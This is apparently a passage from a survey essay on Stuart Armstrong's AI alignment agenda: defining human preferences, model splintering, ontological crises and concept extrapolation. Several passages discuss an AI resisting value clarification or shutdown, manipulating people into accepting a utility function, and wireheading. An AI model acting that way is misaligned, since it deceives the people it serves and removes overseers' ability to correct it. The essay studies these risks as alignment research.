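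Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asked why a mixture of slightly wrong functions should be safer than one slightly wrong function. Averaging them produces another slightly wrong function. A function's weight in the mixture also doesn't guarantee it a share of the AI's resources. If an AI gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples, it has no reason to make some of each and may fill the universe with whichever is more efficient to produce. In the worst case, Demski argued, the right function needs more than half the total weight to be guaranteed any influence on what the AI does.

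Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If people would suffer a steep loss whenever something important ran out, the AI would have a strong reason to preserve it. Demski had also objected that such methods usually assume the right function is somewhere in the mixture. Armstrong answered that U_H is whatever the construction process yields, so a large enough set of candidates contains it by definition. The two agreed that extra information of this kind would reduce the problem, but they did not agree on whether it could eliminate the problem.

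Another of Armstrong's posts, *All I know is Goodhart*, shows why designers have to tell the AI something about how its proxy is likely to fail. If the AI knows only that the proxy may be wrong, and errors in opposite directions are equally likely, the possible errors cancel out and it maximises the proxy exactly as before.

### The cost of leaving values vague

Wei Dai asked whether an AI would ever resolve its uncertainty about people's values. Armstrong answered that some of it was really a kind of vagueness, which he called "fuzziness", rather than uncertainty. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, he imagines simulating 100 reasonable ways of introducing someone to population ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. In 45 simulations the person ends up favouring the largest total wellbeing, in 15 the highest average, and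 in 40 a compromise. There is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions, but somebody still has to decide whether to choose the most common one, mix them in those proportions or give all three equal weight.

Dai objected that an AI that permanently divided its efforts among the values people might have could waste an astronomical amount of resources on values they don't have. It might also resist people's attempts to clarify their values, since people who did so might want to shut it down or change its goal. Armstrong thought the loss could be acceptable if the alternative was likely to be a disaster, particularly as he expected each extra unit of resources to benefit people less than the last. He did not offer a way to keep such an AI open to correction, and described the method as more of a design for limiting an AI's impact.

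Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, challenges a similar practice in welfare economics. Economists often model people's attitudes as precise when they are fuzzy, and Thoma argues that trying to "purify" fuzzy attitudes into the preferences the standard theory requires is futile. The objection applies more strongly to U_H, which must give a definite ranking of every possible world.

Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) still defends averaging over possible utility functions, but concedes to critics that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the designers miss a key variable. For example, no function of world GDP and human survival will make an AI care about happiness. Armstrong gave this as his reason for studying model splintering, so that an AI could add variables as its knowledge and power grew.

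This also weakens the argument that V_H would be safe. An AI can hedge between the concerns on its list and may notice many that people left out, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it will notice them all.

### Limits that Armstrong conceded

Because U_H describes a person at a single moment, it may capture a passing mood. Armstrong suggested averaging it over time, but a short period still gives too much weight to momentary urges, and a long one allows more manipulation and drift.

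The synthesis is supposed to correct factual mistakes. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. U_H would include the wish for happiness and respect, and the AI would steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. A preference based on the belief that trees can think would apply only if trees could think. But a bigot's hatred would remain if it rested on no factual error.

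*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that the deeper problem with relying on preferences is that even consistent preferences a community considers legitimate often cause harm. It proposes a non-negotiable moral floor that would rule out a vast number of actual human preferences. Armstrong's agenda allows for something similar when different people's utility functions are combined, but the floor would then have to come from someone other than the person it restrains.

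Armstrong also suggested some ways to allow for moral growth. Society could make progress without anyone's values changing if the AI gave everyone's values roughly equal weight. People might agree to change their values as part of a bargain, as when an anarchist party moves towards a new member's views and the member moves towards the party's. Designers could schedule people to become less selfish over time, but Armstrong felt this was cheating because the end point would be known in advance. He also worried that human identity might vanish even while an AI satisfied everyone's preferences. In a scenario he took from Nick Bostrom, people hand over more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing of themselves is left.

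One reader objected to the agenda's suggestion that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting U_H, and asked why the AI couldn't let people change U_H when they rebelled against it. The reader suggested that people might learn that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well. If they discovered the manipulation, they could rebel more and trust the AI less.

Manipulation would also undermine one of the few available checks, which is whether people approve of U_H. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can tell a system that respects their choices from one that has shaped what they want. Someone the AI had steered towards U_H would probably approve of it, but their approval would no longer be evidence that U_H was right.

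### Could a capable AI work it out unaided?

Some researchers doubted that anyone needed to define human preferences in advance. In a discussion of the agenda's main requirements, one argued that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, so designers only had to make it want to help. The 2017 proof shows that it is hard to build an explicit system for learning preferences, but this critic didn't think this meant a generally capable AI would find them hard to learn. People help each other every day without a theory of preferences. Even if a good future required such a theory, people might not need it before building the AI.

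Armstrong replied that no amount of intelligence could discover "what humans want" without extra assumptions, because the phrase does not refer to a definite fact. An AI could find out what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but someone has to decide which of these counts as what they want. Another participant thought the critic's proposal postponed the problem, since designers would still have to trust the AI's idea of "help". The critic wasn't convinced that defining help required defining what people want.

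*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the danger with the example of an AI whose designers believe they have programmed it to satisfy human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. It does try to satisfy one human preference, but it is wrong about which preferences matter.

A more practical proposal, made in the comments on *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, was for the AI to find every reasonable way to generalise from what people had told it, create examples on which these generalisations disagreed, and ask people about them. Charlie Steiner replied that people's answers about unfamiliar situations are often contradictory or badly thought out. Two people who want to be healthy may agree about every ordinary case, but only one might be happy to become a cyborg.

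The critic is probably right that an AI could handle much of everyday life without anyone writing down a definition of preferences. Armstrong's reply is stronger when people disagree about what would count as helping them, but it shows only that someone must make assumptions, not that they must use them to build U_H.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues reject a larger part of the project. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Without the reason, an AI is unlikely to extend the preference to new options in ways the person would endorse. The paper suggests modelling a decision in stages. A person first judges the options by several values, such as health, beauty and honesty, then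 weighs these judgements where possible, and then acts.

Preferences also change through learning, reflection and sometimes oppression, and there may be no neutral way to choose which version an AI should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant by admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, letting the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others.

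The paper argues that developers already do something like this. To train chatbots, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. These people usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, not how much they personally want it. The paper accepts that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. But an assistant that added up its scores across every task would have an incentive to steer users towards requests that were easy to satisfy.

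Later work develops this criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for aligning institutions as well as AI. *Position* agrees that alignment is more than matching preferences, but warns that if people with harmful values negotiate the standards, the negotiation itself may endorse those values.

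Armstrong also looked for what lies behind a preference, using mental models, connotations and meta-preferences, and he too doubted that behaviour alone could reveal it. These objections are most damaging to the final step of his agenda, which turns this material into one fixed ranking of worlds. Role-based standards avoid that step and can leave difficult choices to people. But an assistant still needs to know what counts as harm or manipulation in situations nobody discussed when agreeing on the standards, so it faces the same problem of extending concepts.

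### What is useful even if nobody builds U_H

Armstrong thought a definition of U_H could help researchers repair other methods of learning what people want, even if no one ever computed it. These methods include asking people, inferring what they want from their choices, and imagining them reflecting for a very long time. They often give sensible answers, but people lie, choose irrationally, and may drift away from their original values as they reflect. A designer can patch each failure as it appears, but an AI with only a list of patches may not handle a new failure correctly.

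The theory would explain why each patch is needed. When someone lies, what they say differs from what their mental model contains. A choice reveals a preference only within the model the person was using at the time, so someone who buys a ticket for the wrong train by mistake has not shown that they want to go to its destination. Drift during reflection is a failure to combine preferences properly. An AI that understood these reasons could recognise a similar failure in a new situation and fix it itself. The definition would also help researchers decide when to trust ordinary evidence. For example, a person's statements are a good guide to their partial preferences if they are likely to be telling the truth about their mental model.

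Other safety methods may need only a small part of U_H. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong imagines researchers announcing a "low-impact" AI that can give only four outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the researchers can't remember whether the fourth turns on another light or starts a nuclear war. Limiting the number of outputs does not limit their impact, and a rule that limits impact has to include some information about which changes people care about. A robot that avoids breaking vases still disturbs the air currents in the room, and physics alone doesn't explain why only the vases matter.

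Armstrong argued that corrigibility also depends on some human values, because designers need to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. He claimed that such methods need some human values but not all. At least one researcher working on low impact disagreed, and thought that an AI could limit its impact without learning any human values.

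## Detecting when a concept or goal stops being well defined

In August 2020 Armstrong described a problem he called model splintering, which he thought lay behind almost every approach to AI safety, including his own agenda. Designers express a goal or a safety measure in terms of an imperfect model of the world. When they or the AI later adopt a better but still imperfect model, the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

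*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death to show how a concept can stop being well defined. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medicine then made it possible for one of these to happen without the others. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, but that definition will also have to change if anyone learns to rebuild brains.

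The 2019 agenda described an ideal, U_H, for an AI to approximate. Armstrong later wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next.

### Why study the step rather than the ideal

People already extend their morals one step at a time. They start with firm intuitions, meet cases that don't fit their categories, and have to decide what to do with those intuitions. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), Armstrong mentioned "all men are created equal" and votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase did not intend that result, but he thought one led fairly directly to the other.

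Neither moral realists nor their opponents have a finished moral theory that anyone could program, so there is also none to approximate. Armstrong thought people were better at recognising improvements than at describing perfection.

An AI doesn't need a complete theory, which would have to cover every possible universe. Nobody has to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if no one ever creates one. A factory robot can sort objects without a full theory of what they are if its operators remove most of the odd ones first. A theory meant to cover every possibility might also leave some out, such as time travel, if physics turned out to allow it.

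Armstrong uses the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. If AIXI learned quantum mechanics, it would shift probability from programs that simulate classical physics to programs that simulate quantum physics. It reassigns probability in the same way after every observation, so nothing in its algorithm marks this shift as unusual. This doesn't harm its predictions, but if designers gave a similar agent a goal about classical atoms, they would get no warning that the goal had lost its meaning.

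Armstrong accepted that anyone can redescribe such a change afterwards as ordinary learning from evidence. But they must already know which feature the old model lacked, and finding that feature is the hard part.

Studying the step also helps distinguish an AI's mistakes from people's own uncertainty. If a robot flips a Lego block over instead of stacking it on another, people can see the error and correct it. But asking people more questions won't be enough when they have no settled view of the new situation.

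### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}:

- F is the set of features, such as the pressure in a room or the colour of an object.
- E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian physics, these exclude extreme speeds and gravitational fields.
- Q gives the probability of some facts when others are known, written Q(E₁ | E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are subsets of E.

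This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a model that predicts the next observation from earlier ones, and the ideal gas law, which gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount.

A second model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same situations and is better by some measure, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes each environment in E₀*, a subset of E*, to the old environment it corresponds to. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. The map is limited to E₀* because the new model may also cover situations that the old one could not describe.

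To compare the two, an observer translates a question about the old environments into the new model and calculates the answer there:

Q₀*(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that correspond to E₁. The new model is a refinement if Q₀* is at least as good as Q.

Armstrong's example is the move from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. The ideal gas law is the same for every gas. The new model adds a feature for the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up, and q drops this feature. So one old environment, such as a litre of gas at a certain temperature, corresponds to several new ones, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of carbon dioxide.

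At ordinary pressure, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, with textbook constants, agree to within about half a percent for both nitrogen and carbon dioxide. But for one mole in a litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The newer van der Waals model can describe compressed gases that the ideal gas law handled badly.

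Splitting one environment into several does not by itself count as splintering. For example, pressure means the same thing in both models, so an AI with the goal of keeping a tank below a certain pressure could carry on as before.

### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong borrowed his main example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a factory handles two kinds of object, bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium.

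Suppose an AI's first model contains only colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and whether the object is dark. A refactoring of the old reward function R is a reward function R* in the new model that gives the same result wherever the old one applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*

Counting red objects satisfies this condition, but so does counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects. So does any mixture

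α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. An ordinary rube has all four, so it scores α + β + γ + δ, which is always 1. An ordinary blegg has none, so it always scores 0.

The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples gives cube a weight of 1, smooth and dark 0.5 each, and red −1. The next table applies four of these rules to ordinary objects and to two odd ones:

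| Object | Colour only | Texture only | Equal weights | Negative weight on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

As long as the factory contains only ordinary objects, which rule the AI has learned makes no difference. Armstrong points out that even the rule with a negative weight on red works when the AI can see only an object's colour. The AI infers from the other regularities in its model that a red object is a smooth, dark cube, so it counts the object as a rube.

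Adding features therefore doesn't always splinter a reward. The factory could also divide red into "red" and "reddish-purple" without splintering the reward, as long as everything reddish-purple was a rube in other respects. The reward splinters when a red, furred, dark cube arrives, because the refactorings now conflict and the old reward doesn't determine which to follow.

### What makes a refactoring natural

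This preliminary definition is too sensitive. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube. "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except this one" both match the old reward on everything before it, but they disagree about the new object. By this definition, the reward has splintered even though nothing strange has happened. Letting a few more seconds pass would have the same effect.

Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which are simple to define and approximately match the old reward where it applied. A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring, for example because two natural refactorings are not approximately equal.

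Armstrong acknowledged that "simply" and "approximately equal" are weasel words, and whether a concept counts as splintered depends mostly on how they are defined. If one red, furred cube joins a billion ordinary rubes, counting by colour gives 1,000,000,001 rubes and counting by texture gives 1,000,000,000, which are approximately equal by most measures. But if the odd object were a new kind of mind, and the question were whether it had rights, a tolerance that ignored one case in a billion would miss the case that mattered. He suggested measuring the degree of splintering instead of giving a yes or no answer, but someone would still have to choose the measure.

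A rule's simplicity depends on the features used to describe it, much as the 2017 proof depended on the choice of programming language. Armstrong noted that it matters a great deal whether a new model records the temperature itself or only how far it is from normal. In the second case, a rule that changes as soon as conditions become unusual is very short.

Filan pressed Armstrong on this in the interview. The blockchain behind Bitcoin gets longer nearly every day, so it keeps reaching lengths that nobody has seen before. Someone who wants a high bank balance might always want one, or might want one only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and want a low balance after that. Everything they have done so far fits both preferences.

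Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens all the time, but thought few of the continuations were useful. He suggested that the strange ones might cancel out. If someone values a thing at 1 today, they could equally well stop valuing it tomorrow or value it twice as much, and the average of 0 and 2 is still 1. Filan asked how an AI would know that these two changes were equally likely, since averaging 1 with a reversal to −1 would give 0. In reply, Armstrong appealed to complexity, to other human values not reversing without reason, and to people's own meta-preferences.

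These are sensible reasons to ignore the blockchain, but the last two are assumptions about human values. The test for splintering therefore needs some of the same normative assumptions as the 2019 agenda.

### Why an AI must compare its goal with its training

A series of natural refactorings can lead to a result that is not natural at all. Suppose colour and shape always match in training, but vary independently in the wider world. An AI whose model contains only colour learns to count red objects, and then goes through two changes:

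1. It moves into the wider world with the same model. Counting red objects is the only natural continuation.
2. It adds shape to its model. Its reward is already clearly about red objects, so it goes on counting them.

The AI detects no problem at either step, even though the training never showed whether the designers cared about red objects or cubes. If the AI had compared its final model directly with the training, it would have found two natural refactorings that disagree. It would also have noticed the problem when it moved into the wider world if it had added shape to its model before leaving the training environment.

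Armstrong concluded that the AI should always look for splintering by referring directly back to a model of the training environment. This limits the case for studying one step at a time, because even if an AI doesn't need an ideal to aim for, it needs a fixed starting point to return to. It also needs a record of its training detailed enough to reinterpret with features nobody had noticed at the time.

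With such a record, the test can catch some problems that neither the AI nor its designers had noticed. Suppose the AI learns to detect metals, and finds that every rube in training contained palladium while many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. There is then no longer a single natural way to extend the reward, which shows that the AI is out-of-distribution, even though nobody measured metals during training. This could be a false alarm if the designers only wanted red cubes.

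Armstrong hoped to catch wireheading in the same way. An AI wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to measure. The AI's model could contain five features for the objects and five for the matching signals from its detectors. The two sets agree in training, so the reward could refer to either. Once the model includes situations where a detector is wrong, the reward splinters, and the AI can tell that it might have been trained to pursue either one.

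The test could also check people's explanations of how an AI works. If researchers think that a classifier recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms, they can give it labelled examples of that pattern. If its classifications later stop matching the pattern, it can report that the explanation has failed.

One commenter suggested that people often feel surprised or confused when they have to refine their model of the world, and torn when their goals splinter.

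### Concepts that have already splintered

Armstrong extended the definition of splintering from rewards to single features by treating a feature as a reward that is 1 when the feature takes certain values and 0 otherwise. If this reward splinters, so does the feature. For example, "total rest mass" splinters in the move from Newtonian physics to special relativity.

Moral concepts often splinter too. Armstrong imagined Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour has since split into separate ideas, including reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, though people in honour cultures would mostly have felt that it was a single thing. Gender now predicts far less than it did in middle-class Victorian England, where knowing that someone wore dresses was enough to predict that she could not vote.

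Armstrong expected happiness to splinter next. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts and a continuous sense of who they are. An AI might create beings with only some of these. Armstrong thought people would have to choose whether to call such beings happy, although some answers, such as counting statues of happy people as happy, are clearly wrong.

In the talk *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong used the political loyalties of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s as a similar example of strong but underdefined preferences. People could hold all three loyalties while Yugoslavia existed, but its break-up forced them to choose.

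### Later versions of the formalism

A technical post from August 2020 made the definitions more precise. Armstrong allowed features to have several values or none, because white light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. He also sorted refinements into types. Some improve only the probabilities, as when a physicist starts using the sine of an angle to calculate refraction. Some extend the same features to more environments, as when astronomers apply Newtonian mechanics to the whole solar system. Others add new features, such as electromagnetism.

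By February 2021 Armstrong had largely replaced this version with *Generalised models as a category*. Category theory, a branch of mathematics, studies objects through the transformations between them, called morphisms. Armstrong's objects are models, and his morphisms are relations that connect worlds in one model to compatible worlds in another. Unlike the map q, a relation can connect one world to many in either direction.

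A relation is a morphism if the probability of any set of worlds is at most the total probability of the worlds connected to it. Suppose an old model contains only "gas", with a probability of 1, and a new one contains "nitrogen" with 0.8 and "oxygen" with 0.2. Connecting gas to both is allowed because 1 is no more than 0.8 + 0.2, but connecting it only to nitrogen isn't allowed because 1 is greater than 0.8.

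This rule works when both models accurately describe the same reality. It doesn't work for Newtonian mechanics and relativity, because they disagree slightly even at low speeds. In *Generalised models* (July 2021), Armstrong therefore dropped the separate set of environments and allowed imperfect morphisms. He measured the mismatch as the total change in probabilities needed to make the models fit together. If one model gives two worlds probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives the same worlds 0.7 and 0.3, the mismatch is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

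The same post measures how closely a model's features are tied together. In a small version of the gas law, pressure and volume each range from 1 to 4 and temperature is their product. Pressure and volume each carry 2 bits of information and temperature about 3.08, for a total of 7.08. Together, though, the three carry only 4 bits, because there are just 16 equally likely combinations. The difference of 3.08 bits is the overlap between the features. People rely on such ties when they use one feature as a sign of another, and these ties break when a model splinters. The measure has the same weakness as simplicity. Listing temperature twice under different names changes nothing in the world but doubles the overlap to about 6.16 bits.

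A category theorist reviewed this work in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) and found that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms, without which there is little category theory to apply. A relation shows only whether two worlds are compatible, but the models assign probabilities, so two worlds can be compatible yet very unlikely to occur together. The reviewer suggested replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. With the right class of morphisms, mathematicians might be able to prove that certain ways of updating a model are safe, or that others must sometimes fail.

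Armstrong had listed similar weaknesses in his talk, including that the formalism did not properly integrate features or improvements in Q. He told Filan the formalism had reassured him that any change of model, however strange, could be written in one language, but he didn't know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking. It is so general that he could easily construct toy examples in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails. The formalism defines what a detector of splintering should look for, but nobody can run it as a detector.

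### New inputs or a new model?

Koen Holtman, who proposed emergency stop mechanisms for hypothetical general AI in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), thought the mathematics helped untangle several problems but objected to Armstrong's treatment of out-of-distribution inputs. If engineers train a classifier on black cats and white dogs and then show it a white cat, the classifier is out-of-distribution, but its features and probabilities have not changed. Holtman suggested that going out-of-distribution happens to a system, whereas a system causes its own splintering when it changes its model.

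Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the system's surroundings or detecting when they change, but they have to alter the learning system itself to guard against bad changes of model. Holtman agreed that once either problem had occurred, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the system could do itself without being switched off.

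Armstrong's definitions do cover both cases, because a refinement can add environments without adding features. But Holtman's example shows a limit on detection. A classifier that represents only colour will label the white cat "dog" without detecting a conflict. A system can't notice that colour and shape no longer correlate unless it already represents both or learns to. Holtman also pointed out that in AIXI and most neural networks the set of features never formally changes, so it is less obvious where to look for a refinement.

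He recommended avoiding the problem by defining rewards only in terms of features that keep their meaning when the model improves, such as sensor readings and motor commands. This keeps the reward well defined, but a sensor reading is only a sign of what people want, and an agent that wireheads produces the reading without achieving what it was meant to indicate.

Holtman also warned that measures of uncertainty can prevent many failures but will never reveal every unknown danger in advance. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree and one part of a larger process.

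### A concept that fits every problem

Armstrong could connect almost every recent post he read about AI safety to splintering. In his talk, he applied it to ten topics, including Goodhart's law, low-impact AI and "the whole friendly AI problem". In a later post, he and Rebecca Gorman added attainable utility preservation, a method that tries to limit an AI's power by preserving its ability to achieve various goals. The method's formula tracks power well in typical situations but can fail to do so in unusual ones.

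Armstrong warned against this, writing that "cure-alls cure nothing". If every failure of a safety method counts as splintering, calling a failure splintering doesn't help anyone fix it. A commenter on Armstrong's post with Gorman asked what the term added to existing ideas in machine learning, such as underspecification, where a training process could produce many different predictors that perform about equally well. Franklin and colleagues themselves describe splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour.

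The formalism is distinctive because it compares two models with different features, which is hard to express as a change in the distribution of inputs. Splintering is one problem, rather than many, if a solution in one area works in others. Armstrong told Filan that a repainted car and a revolution in physics lie on a single continuum. But when Filan asked whether work on pictures of happy faces would help to extend a concept like legal equality, Armstrong said this was a practical question that he could not yet answer.

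### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011) had studied part of this problem nine years earlier in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. The paper describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal. AIXI avoids such a crisis because its goal refers only to the reward signal it receives. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world, and the signal is only a stand-in for it. The same objection applies to Holtman's proposal.

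De Blanc's solution was to translate new states into old ones. If U is a utility function on the old ontology, and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, then we can score a new state by the average value of U under φ. To choose φ, de Blanc also used a map in the other direction, and a program adjusted both maps until each ontology could simulate the other as closely as possible, including the effects of actions and what the agent would see.

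In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four cells, then discovers that there are five. The program found several locally best answers. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the second row below. The last row applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second of the four old cells:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
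| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal is old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect, but the second carries over less clearly because the middle cell counts as half a success.

Scoring a new state through φ is very close to Armstrong's condition R*(e*) = R(q(e*)). But de Blanc's map covers every new state, so it always gives the agent a goal to act on, even where the old ontology offers little guidance. Armstrong's map covers only the situations that the old model could describe. His definition depends on whether the reward has several reasonable continuations beyond those situations, so it provides a warning rather than a goal. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it was too slow for large ontologies. He also suggested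 studying how people cope with their own ontological crises, which is close to where Armstrong began in 2020.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a related difficulty, the pointers problem. People's values are about latent variables, such as another person's happiness, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly. According to *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, the central question is which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model.

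Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem* uses the example of depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another rather than a single hidden condition. Suppose an AI understands all the symptoms and the links between them but has no concept of depression, while the people it serves can think only in terms of depression and want to be rid of it. The AI should neither convince them that they are cured nor give up its better model for theirs.

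Wentworth suggested finding the most faithful translation between the two models, as de Blanc had. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, and said an AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of several bad translations. He proposed that the AI use whichever models people would trust to track what they care about, as a patient might trust a psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own.

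He also imagined a society whose morality rests on keeping its ancestors' ghosts happy. If people there learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep their other values and drop the explanation, abandon every value they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway. In Armstrong's terms, these are three refactorings. Demski argued that people might not trust their first reaction and would need philosophical help to choose, so an AI could not simply predict what they would do and treat that as the answer.

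More recent work studies when a translation must exist. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) connects mappings between models of human beliefs to linear "ontology translations", which convert one model's features into another's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a more general result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if each observable is enough by itself to determine hers.

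Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, any large enough part is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about a distant part. Any model that explains the connection between the parts must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

The condition is necessary because Bob could choose either observable itself as his latent, and each one trivially accounts for what the two share. Alice's guarantee holds for both choices only if each observable determines her latent.

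Applied to the factory, the theorem explains why "rube" seems so well defined in training. Either colour or texture alone is enough to determine whether an object is a rube, so any agent that accounts for the link between them must have the concept in some form. A red, furred cube breaks this condition. The theorem allows small errors, but it measures them on average. If such cubes are one in a trillion, "rube" still meets the condition almost perfectly, and the theorem doesn't settle how to classify them. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both agents make the same predictions about the observables, but a refinement often changes those predictions.

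## Deciding what an AI should do when its goal has become ambiguous

Armstrong proposes that concept extrapolation should follow when a concept splinters. In *Concept extrapolation key posts*, he describes it as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. Franklin and colleagues add that the extension should preserve as much of the original meaning as possible. They call the process value extrapolation when the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function.

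Suppose developers train an AI on videos of happy people and reward it for each one. The rewards fit the goal "make people happy", but they fit "make videos of happy people" just as well, and a powerful AI that pursued the second goal might fill the universe with such videos. To extend its goal well, the AI first has to think of both candidates. Armstrong told Filan that most of the problem is solved once the AI has thought of the right one. The AI then has to decide how to act while both remain possible. It can ask a person, act cautiously, avoid situations where the candidates conflict, or choose one of them.

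### Questions that people can and can't answer

Asking people works well when a goal is ambiguous to the AI but clear to them. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If the classifier had been designed to consider both as possible targets, it could have shown a radiologist an image of an untreated collapsed lung, and a single answer would have identified the right one.

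The question can also help the developers. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an exchange with Armstrong, who gave the example of an algorithm that asks someone to label a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The algorithm has no deep understanding of faces or words, but people can see from its question which features it is comparing.

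Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Armstrong suggested that an AI should ask for it only when its reward splinters. One reader questioned how this would work in practice, since an image classifier can show people a puzzling picture, but it is much less clear how a future AI could show them an abstract concept that has splintered.

Other questions have no settled answer. Armstrong's favourite example is a humanoid race engineered to want very strongly to be slaves, but not to enjoy it. People who have never thought about this may answer differently depending on how the AI describes the case, and asking more people won't reveal a value they don't yet have. Armstrong therefore told Filan that asking people was only a stopgap for current systems.

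An AI can't tell these two situations apart from its candidates alone, because it has several in both. It also needs to know whether people's own concept has splintered. One sign of this would be that people's answers change with the wording or order of the questions.

Rohin Shah, the lead researcher in the 2019 experiments on learning human biases, thought that deferring to people would cover most cases. The discussion under Armstrong's post *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* includes an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs someone deploys, either of which would lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah replied that the AI should act like a well-motivated personal assistant, explaining the options truthfully and asking which one the person wants. If the answer would depend on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how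 the person would like to be questioned. If that fails too, it should choose at random or take an average.

Another commenter worried about philosophical arguments that an AI had optimised to persuade. People who read them might adopt values they would otherwise have rejected, but refusing to read them would cut people off from philosophical discussion. Shah suggested that a person's own AI could warn them that an argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. The commenter answered that people can also fall for bad counterarguments.

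Shah's claim covered only failures caused by an AI not knowing what people value, and he treated persuasion as a different problem. But when people have no settled view, the AI's explanation may create the preference that the AI then records. Shah's last resort, averaging the candidates, is also a rule the designers have already chosen for the AI rather than a way of asking people.

### The worst case or the average

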